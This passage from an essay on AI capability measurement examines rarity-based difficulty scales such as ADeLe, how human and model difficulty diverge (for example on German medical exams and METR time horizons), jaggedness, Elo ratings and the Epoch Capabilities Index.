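| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 670-fold |
| Learning and abstraction | 3.2 | about 100-fold |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | about 9-fold |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | about 7-fold |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | about 2.5-fold |

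If these figures are even roughly right, levels on different scales are not comparable. Going from level 1 to level 4 makes success about 4 times rarer on the comprehension scale and about 33,000 times rarer on the volume scale, yet a model with an ability of 4 on both would look equally strong in both. On the scale for understanding other minds, items at higher levels even seemed easier for people, which the researchers put down to a shortage of questions at levels 3 and 4.

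However, the bases are too uncertain to use as corrections. None of the five tests included a 16-hour task, so the steep line for volume can only be based on the lower levels. Language models also produced both the level ratings and the estimates of the world's success rate. If they overestimate the difficulty of the same wordy questions in both, the two will agree because of that shared error. *Tracking AI progress* judges the extrapolation to the whole of humanity too fragile to use.

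Its alternative is to compare models with a stated group of people. It uses 183 TIMSS questions for 13- to 14-year-olds to define a hypothetical student who solves every question that at least 20% of the real students solved, and no others. Applying ADeLe's procedure to this student's answers gives an ability profile like a model's. The best models surpassed this student between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on every group of scales where a comparison was possible. This gives only one reference point, but it is based on real students' results.

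Zhou and colleagues claim more than equal steps between levels. They call their scales ratio scales, on which an item at level 6 makes twice the demand of one at level 3. The rarity rule can't support this, because its zero depends on the arbitrary requirement that 95% of groups include a success. If the rule required only half of the groups to include one, and we allowed fractional levels, the same two items would be at levels 5.4 and 2.4, a ratio of 2.3. The rule would give an interval scale, like Celsius, if the base were constant, but with the fitted bases the size of one level differs from scale to scale.

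### Levels without a claim about rarity

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) uses similar levels but doesn't claim that they match fixed shares of the population. Loosely, most adults could do a level 1 task, and only a small minority could do a level 5 task. In the paper's statistical model, each level multiplies difficulty by about 2.7. This is a modelling choice that keeps the calculation simple, and the paper doesn't present it as a fact about people.

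The researchers started with 18 capabilities of their own, including working memory and theory of mind, and had two language models rate about 19,500 benchmark items on them. The models hardly agreed on two of the capabilities, "attention and inhibitory control" and remembering to do something later, so the researchers dropped those. Many of the other 16 tended to occur in the same items, which made it impossible to tell which one a system lacked, so the researchers merged the 16 into eight. This suggests that other sets of rubrics won't necessarily produce the good agreement between raters that ADeLe's did.

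To find out what jobs require, the study surveyed 410 employees in six kinds of work, from warehouses to programming. Each employee picked the five most important activities in their job. For each activity, they designed an imaginary robot helper by choosing five capabilities and dividing 100 points among them. The researchers then used these points as weights to average the capabilities of each of six AI systems. The systems' strengths varied more between capabilities than between model families, while the different activities drew on much the same core capabilities.

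The resulting scores rank systems for a task but don't show whether any of them can do it. The study uses a geometric mean, so a system with capabilities of 4 and 4 on two equally important dimensions scores 4, and so does a system with 16 and 1. If the task requires at least 2 on both, only the first system can do it. Prunty and colleagues accept this limit and recommend using the scores to choose which systems to try first. They could have asked employees what levels each task demands and compared those directly with a system's abilities, but they thought this impractical for a whole organisation.

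### The bottom of the scale

The rarity rule puts every task that at least 95% of people can do at level 0. An item that one person in 20 would fail gets the same level as an item that one in a million would fail, so the scale can't distinguish among the very easy tasks that AI systems sometimes fail. Researchers could extend the scale downwards by measuring how rare failure is, but ADeLe doesn't.

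The choice of population causes another problem. Romero and colleagues' world population includes babies and people with dementia. Roughly one person in twelve is under five, so no written question could reach a success rate of 95%, and none could be at level 0 by head count. ADeLe's rubrics define even level 0 differently, as making no demand at all on the ability in question.

### Where people run out

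The rarity rule ends near level 10 because there are only about eight billion people. At level 9, a random group would contain a billion people, an eighth of humanity. For 95% of such groups to include a solver, at least 23 people in the world must be able to solve the item. Anything rarer would require groups of ten billion, which is more people than exist. Applying the formula anyway puts an item that exactly one living person can solve at about level 10.4.

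A problem that no one can solve has no level, because its success rate is zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined. This is true of every open problem in mathematics, whether it needs a small new trick or a new theory.

Rarity also changes as people's abilities change. Reading a simple sentence would have been at a higher level of difficulty when few people could read. It requires just as much of the reader today, but schools have made the skill more common.

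A rubric can still describe differences beyond this point. On the volume scale, level 6 would mean 160 hours of work and level 8 would mean 16,000 hours, about eight years of full-time work. A level 10 task would take 800 working years, more than any individual has, but the description would still make sense. Designers could similarly count the steps in a deduction or the people whose beliefs a system must track.

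However, these descriptions would no longer share a unit. Zhou and colleagues considered calibrating their reasoning scale with generated problems of growing complexity, but rejected the idea because each scale would then have its own measure of difficulty. Rarity among people was meant to make levels of logic and knowledge comparable. It can't do so above level 10, so we would have no grounds for saying that a 50-step deduction is as demanding as an 800-year task.

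### Do such scales saturate?

Zhou and colleagues present ADeLe as a set of scales that do not saturate. This is true in the sense that the numbers have no upper limit and researchers can add harder items without much changing older models' scores. Unlike a percentage, which stops at 100, an ability score can rise from 5 to 8 if there are items hard enough to show it.

The current items can't measure how far a model's ability extends above 5, because GPT-4o rated none of them above that level. The 5+ category also doesn't distinguish between a question that 200,000 people can answer and one that nobody can. *Tracking AI progress* reports that the best of the 21 models it covers have abilities above 5 on every scale. Their scores therefore depend on how reliably they answer questions below their limits.

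Suppose a model passes 90% of the items at level 5. If its log-odds of success fall by 1 with each level, its predicted success rate reaches 50% at level 7.2. If they fall by 0.5, it reaches 50% at level 9.4. At level 1, the predicted rates are 99.8% and 98.5%, so a few mistakes on trivial items could change the estimated ability by more than two levels. METR's time horizons have the same weakness when a model can do most of the longest tasks.

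To keep the curve from drifting, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial data point with zero success at level 20 and give it half of the total weight in the fit. Under the rarity rule, we would have to search about four billion Earths to find one person who could solve an item at that level. The assumption is harmless for weak models, whose curves have already fallen by level 5. It does little to help choose between the two curves in the example above, because both are close to zero by level 20.

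The researchers acknowledge the shortage of hard items and propose a second rubric that would divide the 5+ category into levels from 5 to 10+. This would cover almost the entire range in which rarity among people is meaningful. The rubric would be difficult to apply, since the five researchers who checked GPT-4o's ratings already found some items beyond their expertise. To tell level 8 from level 9, a rater would have to judge whether about a hundred people in the world could solve a problem or about a thousand.

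## Whether people and machines find the same things hard

Scales based on human performance, such as how long a task takes people or how few of them succeed, can measure difficulty for machines only if tasks that are harder for people are generally harder for machines too. The correlation doesn't have to be perfect, but the weaker it is, the less reliably we can use a system's place on the scale to predict whether it will manage the next task.

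### Two items in opposite order

The same problem arises between groups of people, and test designers call it differential item functioning. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) defines it as test-takers of equal ability having different chances of answering an item correctly because they belong to different groups. For example, a reading question about cricket may be harder for American pupils than for equally good readers in India.

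Suppose a test has two items. One asks for the product of two eight-digit numbers within a minute, without a calculator. The other asks how many objects are in a cluttered picture.

| Group | Long multiplication | Counting objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Machines | 90% | 10% | 50% |

By average score, people and machines are equally able. On the item curve with a = 1, the logarithm of the odds of success is ability minus difficulty, which is −2.2 for a 10% chance and +2.2 for a 90% chance. Subtracting one item's log odds from the other's cancels out ability and leaves the difference in difficulty. Multiplication is therefore 4.4 units harder than counting for people and 4.4 units easier than counting for machines.

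Here each group does better on one of the two items, so no single difficulty for each item fits both groups. Giving each group its own overall ability doesn't solve this, because the more able group should then do better on both items.

The scores also can't show whether multiplication is unusually easy for machines, counting is unusually hard for them, or both. To find out, testers need other items that they know are equally hard for both groups. When they compare pupils from two regions, they can usually assume this of most of the test, but nobody has such a set of items for people and machines.

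A test item that works differently for two groups isn't necessarily faulty. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) examined 42,180 items from American school tests in English and mathematics. Many of the words linked to group differences came from minor topics that the designers had included on purpose. Likewise, if a test is meant to cover vision, a counting item that only machines find hard belongs in it.

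German medical exams provide a real case in which two groups of questions have opposite orders of difficulty for students and AI models. In *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 7,485 official questions for which they also had student results. The table shows results for the first of the two exams. Its last column shows how much the log-odds of a correct answer drop from text questions to questions with images.

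| Test-taker | Text only | With images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (average) | 71.2% | 64.3% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.6% | 97.3% | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 82.5% | 3.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 94.5% | 46.2% | 3.0 |

Mistral Large 3 did far better than the students on text questions and far worse on image questions, so no single score can rank it against them. The drop in scores from text to image questions is only a rough measure of the difficulty that images add, because the two sets of questions also differ in other ways. But all the test-takers faced the same questions, and the models' scores fell several times as much as the students' did. On the second exam, Mistral Large 3 beat the students on both kinds of question, perhaps because that exam's case descriptions often made the image unnecessary.

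### Carries, letters and contest problems

Evidence that people and machines rank tasks in the same order of difficulty comes from simple tasks. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models, the strongest of which was GPT-4. It measured the difficulty of an addition by the number of carries and that of an anagram by the number of letters, then converted both into the percentage of people that volunteers expected to fail. This was 35% for adding 24,427 and 7,120, and 97% for unscrambling a 16-letter word.

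The models gave fewer right answers as these ratings rose. The correlations were high on all five kinds of task in the study, except for one family of models on addition. A likely reason is that each carry gives both models and people another chance to make a mistake.

However, models made errors on even the easiest tasks. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", then succeed when the same sum was written with a plus sign. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items. How hard people found a task therefore helped to predict whether a model would fail, but no tasks were so easy that users could stop checking the answers.

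The study also excluded models that use tools or reason at length. A system that can run a program adds two 100-digit numbers as reliably as two four-digit ones, so carries no longer predict its mistakes. They wouldn't predict the mistakes of people with calculators either. Whether tasks rank in the same order of difficulty for two groups can therefore depend on the tools each group is allowed.

Later studies of harder questions found much weaker agreement. *RIDE* (2025) compared human ratings of competition mathematics problems with difficulties estimated from 35 models' answers, and found a rank correlation of 0.34. Kendall's coefficient was 0.25, which means that, ignoring ties, the problem people rated as harder was also harder for the models in about 62% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

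*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation between human and model difficulty on most of its datasets. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, some of the correlations were negative.

These correlations are weak partly because the ratings record opinions about difficulty, often on a scale as coarse as "easy", "medium" and "hard". Cirkel and colleagues used students' actual results instead, but the correlations were still only 0.32 on one exam and 0.33 on the other.

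The questions that were hardest for students and those that were hardest for models overlapped only slightly. The first exam had 128 text questions that at most 30% of students got right, and 93 that at least two of the top models got wrong. Only 12 questions were on both lists. If the lists were unrelated, we would expect about four, so there was some agreement. On the 128 questions, students averaged 22%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.4 scored 99%.

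A ceiling effect probably lowers these correlations. Eleven of the 13 models scored above 94% on the first exam's text questions, so the models' results varied little from one question to the next. The true correlation may be higher than 0.32, but finding out would require harder questions.

Cirkel and colleagues had five models describe samples of the questions without telling them how the samples had been chosen. According to their descriptions, questions that were hard only for models tended to involve classifying situations or choosing the proper next step, sometimes under legal or ethical rules. Questions that were hard only for students tended to involve scientific mechanisms or recalling narrow facts. This pattern is tentative because no human experts checked the descriptions. The prompts also left out that the questions came from German exams, which may have made the legal ones harder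 for the models.

### Long tasks outside software

Within software, the time a task takes people predicts AI success well. Nguyen and Fithian found a strong relationship on METR's tasks, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was flat. But tasks of the same length still differ a good deal in how hard they are for a particular system. If an AI's chance of success depended only on a task's length, about 60% of its sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

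Nguyen and Fithian also cite a study that found a much weaker relationship in other kinds of work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on examples of 6,648 at least partly text-based tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations. People with experience of the work then estimated how long each would take a person and rated the models' results from 1 to 9. The study counted a result as a success if it was rated 7 or more, which meant it was usable without edits.

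In the occupational study, a tenfold increase in the time a task takes people lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27. When the researchers fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, the drop was 1.08. Starting from a 60% success rate, a tenfold increase in task length would lower the predicted rate to 53% in the occupational study and 34% on METR's tasks.

The slope also varied between job families. In 11 of the 22, success clearly fell as tasks got longer. In the other 11, which included law and food preparation, the researchers couldn't distinguish the slope from zero.

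Mistakes in the reported times can flatten such a curve, but the researchers calculate that the typical time would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. The slope for computer and mathematical jobs was only 0.29, so the subject matter doesn't explain it either. The design of the tasks is a more likely cause. Answers to METR's tasks have to pass an automatic check, whereas workers judged answers to the occupational tasks by whether a manager would accept them. The occupational prompts also contained all the information needed, and the models had to answer within 700 words. If a report takes someone two days because they have to track down the figures, a prompt that supplies the figures removes most of the work.

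The study shows that the time people need for such tasks is a poor predictor of AI success on them, but this is weaker evidence that different tasks are hard for people and machines. A task can take people a long time without being hard, as when someone types up a long interview.

A flat curve makes time horizons misleading. With a slope of 0.27, a system's horizon would grow tenfold if its success rate on tasks of a given length rose from 60% to 66%. With a slope of 1.08, the rate would have to rise to 82% for the horizon to grow as much. Mertens and colleagues found that the task length for a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, but for this reason they prefer to report success rates.

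METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excluded benchmarks on which doubling a task's length lowered the log-odds of success by less than 0.25 for most models. The slope in the occupational study is equivalent to a drop of 0.08 per doubling, and the steepest job family reaches only 0.12. By METR's standard, a time horizon would not be a meaningful measure for any of the job families.

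### Minutes in one field, hours in another

The time a task takes people can predict whether a model will succeed within a field, but it can mislead when we compare fields. In METR's 2025 comparison, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in programming, science questions and mathematics contests. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If a model's horizon was 100 minutes for programming and 50 times shorter for computer use, a two-minute job of clicking through menus was about as hard for it as a 100-minute programming job.

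Inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for part of the difference. OSWorld, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to them. Computer use was improving at about the same rate as programming but was just under two years behind, since a fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings at about four months each. At equal rates of improvement, the ratio between their horizons stays the same, so computer use could improve rapidly without catching up. Tesla's self-driving system was improving much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months.

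Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives an example in the other direction. When the best systems completed little more than 40% of OSWorld's tasks, which took people about two minutes each, AI could already find information in texts that most people would need days to read. Computer-use scores have since risen, but the example shows how widely AI's time horizons can differ between kinds of task at one moment. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

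METR found no useful time horizon for video. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. A question about a long video doesn't necessarily take a person long to answer, since they can skip through the video. METR suggests reporting a plain percentage in such cases.

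Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. A jagged system does some hard things well and some easy things badly, by human standards.

### Equal scores, different mistakes

Even if people and machines find different fields hard, they might find the same items hard within each field. Comparing their mistakes on the same items is a direct way to check. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 3,957 items that people and AI both often get wrong, from tasks such as checking facts or spotting deception. Committees of three people got 62.5% of them right, and a Claude Sonnet model got 65.3%.

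The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of the items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Their results therefore differed on 28% of the test, although their overall scores were almost the same. Some of these differences would occur by chance even if people and the model found the same items hard. Errors had a correlation of 0.41 between people and models, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. People and models therefore find many of the same items hard, but the overlap is greater between these two models, even though they come from rival companies.

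The difference between 0.41 and 0.60 may overstate how unlike people and models are. Three people hired online can be careless or tired, and random mistakes lower any correlation. The choice of items also matters, because the researchers left out benchmarks on which a model scored 70% or more in screening but did not apply the same limit to people.

### One number, none or many

Some critics argue that people and AI can't be placed on a one-dimensional scale of intelligence. A forum post, *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI*, gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269 but could program and write in dozens of languages. The post's author can't imagine a person with that combination of abilities.

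Several replies defended the line as a rough summary. One reader gave the 269-word task to OpenAI's o3, which got it right. Another expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years, so a single line would describe the trend well enough. The author replied that even then the line would be a poor description, because AI might be superhuman at advanced mathematics but only moderately good at ordering pizza.

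The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) generalize the objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", combining superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within a single field. One obvious blunder or one high IQ score is therefore weak evidence of its overall capability. In their view, general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Reducing it to one number requires weighting each kind of task, and equally reasonable weights can give very different results.

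Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in vision, while another scores 60 and 65. With equal weights, the first leads by 65 to 62.5. If vision counts for 60% of the total, the second leads by 63 to 60. But a system that scores 95 and 70 beats both whatever the weights.

The objection therefore depends on which systems are being compared. When a new model is better than its predecessor at nearly everything, almost any reasonable average will rank them correctly, and a single number does little harm. When each system is clearly better at some tasks, the ranking depends on how the tasks are weighted. This is the case for people and current AI systems, so a single ranking of the two mostly reflects the choice of tasks. If AI comes to surpass people at everything, the weights will no longer affect the ranking, but they will still affect the size of AI's lead.

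The alternative to a single scale is to report a profile of abilities, as ADeLe does with its 18 scales. A profile would show that Mistral Large 3 is strong on medical text and weak on medical images. This requires a weaker assumption than a single scale does, but tasks within each ability must still have the same order of difficulty for people and machines.

Categories designed for people may also divide models' abilities in the wrong places. On the second German exam, the questions that were hard only for models seemed to share a type of task rather than a medical specialty, so scores broken down by specialty could miss the weakness. Testers can check for this by ranking the questions in each category by difficulty, once from people's results and once from models' results. If the rankings differ, testers can split the category, though each new scale then has fewer questions and a larger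 margin of error.

A profile is better than an average for comparing people with machines, even though it doesn't show which is ahead overall. An employer who wants to know whether a system can read X-rays learns little from an average that includes its scores for writing poetry.

### The bat scientist

In one joke about jaggedness, a bat scientist writes a report on humans and finds their abilities jagged, because their vision is astonishing but their biosonar is atrocious.

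If we measure the abilities of people and bats relative to one species' scores, that species' profile looks even and the other's looks jagged. Suppose we could measure sight and sonar on scales that favour neither species, and people scored 80 and 2 while bats scored 20 and 90. Dividing each score by the human one gives people 1 and 1, and bats 0.25 and 45. Dividing by the bats' scores instead gives bats 1 and 1, and people 4 and 0.02.

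Calling AI jagged describes a mismatch between its abilities and ours, and people would look just as jagged if AI's abilities were the standard. People can't work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads and recite them, and they forget most of what they read. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list such limits to argue that making human strengths the standard for general intelligence is anthropocentric, and they ask why apes shouldn't be the standard instead.

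Human-relative measurements can still be correct. In the joke's example, people see four times as well as bats in either set of units. A bat scientist could also confirm that people count the objects in a picture more reliably than some AI model does. The bat would disagree about whether counting objects belongs on the test, how much weight it should get relative to catching moths in the dark, and which species' abilities are normal.

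A purpose can justify these choices. People have good reason to ask whether a machine can do the work that people do, and human performance is the right comparison for that question. The choices are a mistake only when someone presents the result as a neutral measure of intelligence.

The human unit fails for abilities that people lack, just as human time and rarity fail for tasks that no one can do. If people scored 0 for sonar instead of 2, we couldn't express the bats' score of 90 as a multiple of the human score.

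## Scales fitted to results: Elo ratings, item response theory and capability indices

A scale doesn't need a human unit if ability and difficulty can be estimated from results alone. Chess players have been rated this way for decades, and the ratings kept working after machines overtook every human player. AI researchers now apply similar statistics to models, with benchmarks in place of opponents.

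### Chess ratings

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the best-known rating system. It predicts a player's score in a game from the difference between the two players' ratings. For player A against player B, the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, so if there are no draws, E is A's chance of winning. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance, 200 points 76%, and 400 points 91%, or odds of ten to one. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

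After a game, both players' Elo ratings change according to how far the result differed from the expected score. Suppose a player rated 1500 beats one rated 1700. The winner's expected score was 0.24 and a win counts as 1, so the difference is 0.76. If the rating system multiplies this difference by 20, the winner gains about 15 points and the loser loses the same number.

The Bradley–Terry model gives the same predictions. Each player has a strength, and A's odds of beating B equal A's strength divided by B's. Doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of beating any opponent and adds about 120 points to the Elo rating. A player who always loses has a strength of zero, which makes strength a ratio scale for the odds of winning. Elo ratings have an arbitrary zero and form only an interval scale, so a 2800 player is not twice as good as a 1400 player.

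The formula doesn't refer to people, so ratings can continue past the best human. If a chess program is favored ten to one over a champion rated 2800, the program's rating is 3200. A newer program favored ten to one over the older one would be rated 3600. The formula predicts that the newer program would be favored a hundred to one over the champion, even if the two never play.

Measuring a large Elo gap requires programs of intermediate strength. If a program wins all 100 of its games against the champion, the best estimate of the gap is infinite, just as it is for a test-taker with a perfect score. But if each program in a chain scores about 76% against the one before, each step adds a measurable 200 points. Adding these gaps assumes that strength is a single quantity. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors, no set of ratings can predict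 the results.

The shape of the curve matters most for large rating gaps. Elo originally assumed that performances follow a bell curve. For a 100-point gap, this gives almost the same prediction as the formula above, but for an 800-point gap it predicts one upset in about 430 games, while the formula predicts one in about 100. Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis* that chess ratings changed to the present curve because weaker players won more often than the bell curve predicted. Chess had enough games between unequal players to show this difference.

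### When nobody loses

Ratings based on winning also have a ceiling, because chess programs that hardly ever make a serious mistake mostly draw with each other. If one program beats another in 2% of games and draws the rest, its average score is 51%, which makes it only 7 Elo points stronger. If perfect play leads to a draw, no program could do better than draw against a perfect one.

Organisers of computer chess tournaments avoid this by starting games from unbalanced positions, in which one side already has an advantage. Suppose two programs take turns with the better side, and the stronger program wins 90% of its games from that side, the weaker one wins 60%, and all the other games are draws. The stronger program now averages 57.5%, so it is rated about 53 Elo points higher than the weaker one, even though neither program has changed.

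Unbalanced openings restore the spread of results, much as harder questions do on a saturated test, but they also change what the ratings measure. Lewis points out that programs this good would never have reached such positions from the normal start. The ratings may measure an extra part of chess skill, or skill at a slightly different game.

He adds that the odds of winning can exaggerate a small advantage. Suppose Alice is 10% more productive than Bob and they repeatedly apply for the same jobs. Employers who can reliably detect a 1% difference will nearly always hire Alice, while those who can detect only a 50% difference will hire her little more than half the time. Her "job rating" would be far higher with the first employers, though her productivity lead is the same.

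### Questions as opponents

A benchmark question can serve as an opponent, which the model beats by answering correctly. The item response curve, which gives the probability of a correct answer at each level of ability, is then the Elo formula in different units. For items with a discrimination of 1, one unit of ability is worth about 174 Elo points.

This gives another way to compare scores of 60% and 40%. The odds of a right answer are 3 to 2 for one system and 2 to 3 for the other, so the first has 2.25 times the strength, measured by odds on those questions. Being good at chess is mostly a matter of winning games of chess, but being good at mathematics is more than answering a particular set of questions. We therefore need a further argument to treat a scale of odds as a scale of ability.

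### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR uses human time to compare models that are too far apart in ability for any single benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into one scale instead, with the equation

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. σ is the logistic curve, so the formula is the item curve with a benchmark's average score in place of a single right or wrong answer.

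The researchers fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A full table would have 6,802 scores, so more than four-fifths were missing. The equation can still place two models with no benchmark in common on the same scale, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they took. The fit used no information about release dates or computing power.

Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks according to its *Overview*. The equation fits equally well if every C and D rises by the same amount, or if all of them double and every slope halves. Epoch AI therefore has to choose a zero and a unit, which it does by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to its *Methodology*.

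The slope determines how wide a range of models a benchmark can separate. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the original ARC-AGI puzzles both have a difficulty of 145.4 but very different slopes.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 extra points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI is better at separating models of similar ability but saturates sooner.

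On this scale, Epoch AI puts the original GPT-4 at 126 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162. Some scores are much more precise than others. GPT-5.1 scores 149.6, with a 90% interval only about 2 points wide, while StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a weak model from 2023, scores 54, with an interval from 33 to 72. This is partly because the two reference models have no uncertainty by definition, so models close to them look more precise. It is also because the weakest models score well above the floor on few benchmarks.

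One number predicts a model's results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues found that the equation explained 81% of the variation. Estimated capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, while the median single benchmark explained 62%. However, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models did the reverse. An analysis of almost the same data found a second dimension along these lines, which its author named "Claudiness".

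### Joining two tests

A small example of the joining has three models and two tests, each test with a slope of 1. Only model B takes both tests.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | – |
| B | 88% | 12% |
| C | – | 50% |

With a slope of 1, a model's capability minus the test's difficulty equals the logarithm of the model's odds of success. On the old test, A's score of 27% puts it about 1 unit below the test's difficulty and B's 88% puts it about 2 units above, so B is about 3 units ahead of A. On the new test, B's 12% puts it about 2 units below the difficulty and C's 50% puts it level, so C is about 2 units ahead of B. C is therefore about 5 units ahead of A, although they have never taken the same test. The new test is about 4 units harder than the old one.

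B is the only link between the tests, and its scores are far enough from 0% and 100% to be useful. If the old test had been much too easy for B, and B had scored 99.5% on it, C would be 8.3 units ahead of A. At 99.9%, C would be 9.9 units ahead. That difference of 1.6 units comes from four questions in a thousand, which a few mistakes in the answer key could easily account for. In the middle of the scale, going from 500 to 504 right answers out of a thousand would move B by less than 0.02 units.

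A perfect score would put B infinitely far ahead. Epoch AI's method avoids this by capping scores at 99.9%. The cap is arbitrary, and a cap of 99.99% would put B another 2.3 units higher.

The fitting procedure gives little weight to scores near 0% or 100%. Suppose chance differences in testing typically change a score of 50% by about 10 percentage points, the value on which Epoch AI centres its starting assumption. On a test with a slope of 1, a score of 50% then locates the model to within about 0.4 units, while a score of 99.5% locates it only to within roughly 3 units. Epoch AI also leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. These precautions make the index rely less on weak links, but they can't strengthen those links. A model that scored above 90% on every benchmark would be left off the index until someone wrote harder tests.

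New benchmarks have the same problem, because scores near zero give very little information about the slope. Suppose the best model so far scores 1% on a new test. If the slope is 1, the test's difficulty is 4.6 units above that model's ability, but if the slope is 2, it is only 2.3 units above. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had yet done well on them.

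In the comments on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, one reader asked for evidence that the index will still work once today's benchmarks saturate, and suggested using old, saturated benchmarks to extend it to models from before 2023. That would be a useful test, because connecting GPT-2 to GPT-4 on one scale requires the same kind of links as connecting today's models to much stronger ones.

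### Are the steps equal?

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI scale as linear. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper trend means faster progress. Other quantities need not rise linearly with ECI scores. When the index came out, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

Lewis disputes that the steps are equal. Benchmark scores show that one model is better than another, but how much better depends on the logistic curve, which Ho and colleagues chose by convention. They also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve.

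The choice of curve hardly matters in the middle of a test. The step from 27% to 88% is 3 times the step from 27% to 50% on the logistic curve, and 2.7 times on the straight line. The choice matters much more near the top. Going from 88% to 99.5% takes 1.7 times as much improvement as going from 50% to 88% on the logistic curve, but less than a third as much on the straight line. Counting upsets could show which curve fits chess, but AI benchmark scores near 0% and 100% are too noisy for a similar test.

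In practice, combining many benchmarks with overlapping ranges keeps most comparisons away from the ends of the curve. Lewis expects that a different curve would leave the broad trend much the same, provided that every benchmark shares it. He has more serious doubts that all benchmarks share a single curve shape. The equation lets them differ in difficulty and slope but not in shape, and there is no obvious reason why scores on chess puzzles, science questions and programming jobs should all depend on general capability in exactly the same way.

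If each benchmark's curve can have its own shape, we can stretch or squeeze any part of the capability scale and reshape the curves to match. This changes the distances between models but not their order or predicted scores, so the results determine only the order unless we assume that the curves share a shape.

Models' ranks are a poor basis for measuring the speed of progress. Suppose a company has a model far better than any other. If the company releases it straight away, the top rank rises by one. If it first releases 99 small upgrades leading to the same model, the top rank rises by a hundred. The correlation between ECI scores and models' ranks is about 0.97, so a chart of ranks would look much like a chart of the index, even though ranks are not equal steps of ability.

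Ho and colleagues' results show how hard the distances are to interpret. They estimated that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people had found the earlier jump more impressive. The researchers suggested that people had got used to the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or that the data on older models were too sparse. Lewis thinks the sizes of the jumps mostly reflect the assumptions of the fit, but the scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

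Lewis accepts that we know something about the distances between ECI scores. Raising every score to the 250th power would preserve the order, but he accepts that the result would be a worse measure of ability than the original. The index is probably good enough to tell a very large gap from a very small one, but it is hard to tell from it whether one gap is twice another.

### Has progress sped up?

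Whether progress has doubled in speed depends on the distances between scores. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.35 units a year until spring 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, a factor of 1.95. If we counted each unit above the level reached by then as half a unit, the trend would be almost straight and every model would keep its rank. In simulated data where progress never sped up, the researchers' method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, so they recommend using it only alongside other evidence.

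Lewis offers a different explanation for the change in 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared, along with many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Designers write tests to separate current models, so the new benchmarks may have favoured what the new models were good at. The index would then have moved from measuring one mixture of abilities to another. In support, Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones.

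This is suggestive but far from conclusive, as he admits. The newer benchmarks may really separate models more sharply, in which case the equation has handled them correctly. Or the older ones may only appear to have shallow slopes because most models tested on them score near the ceiling, where scores vary little.

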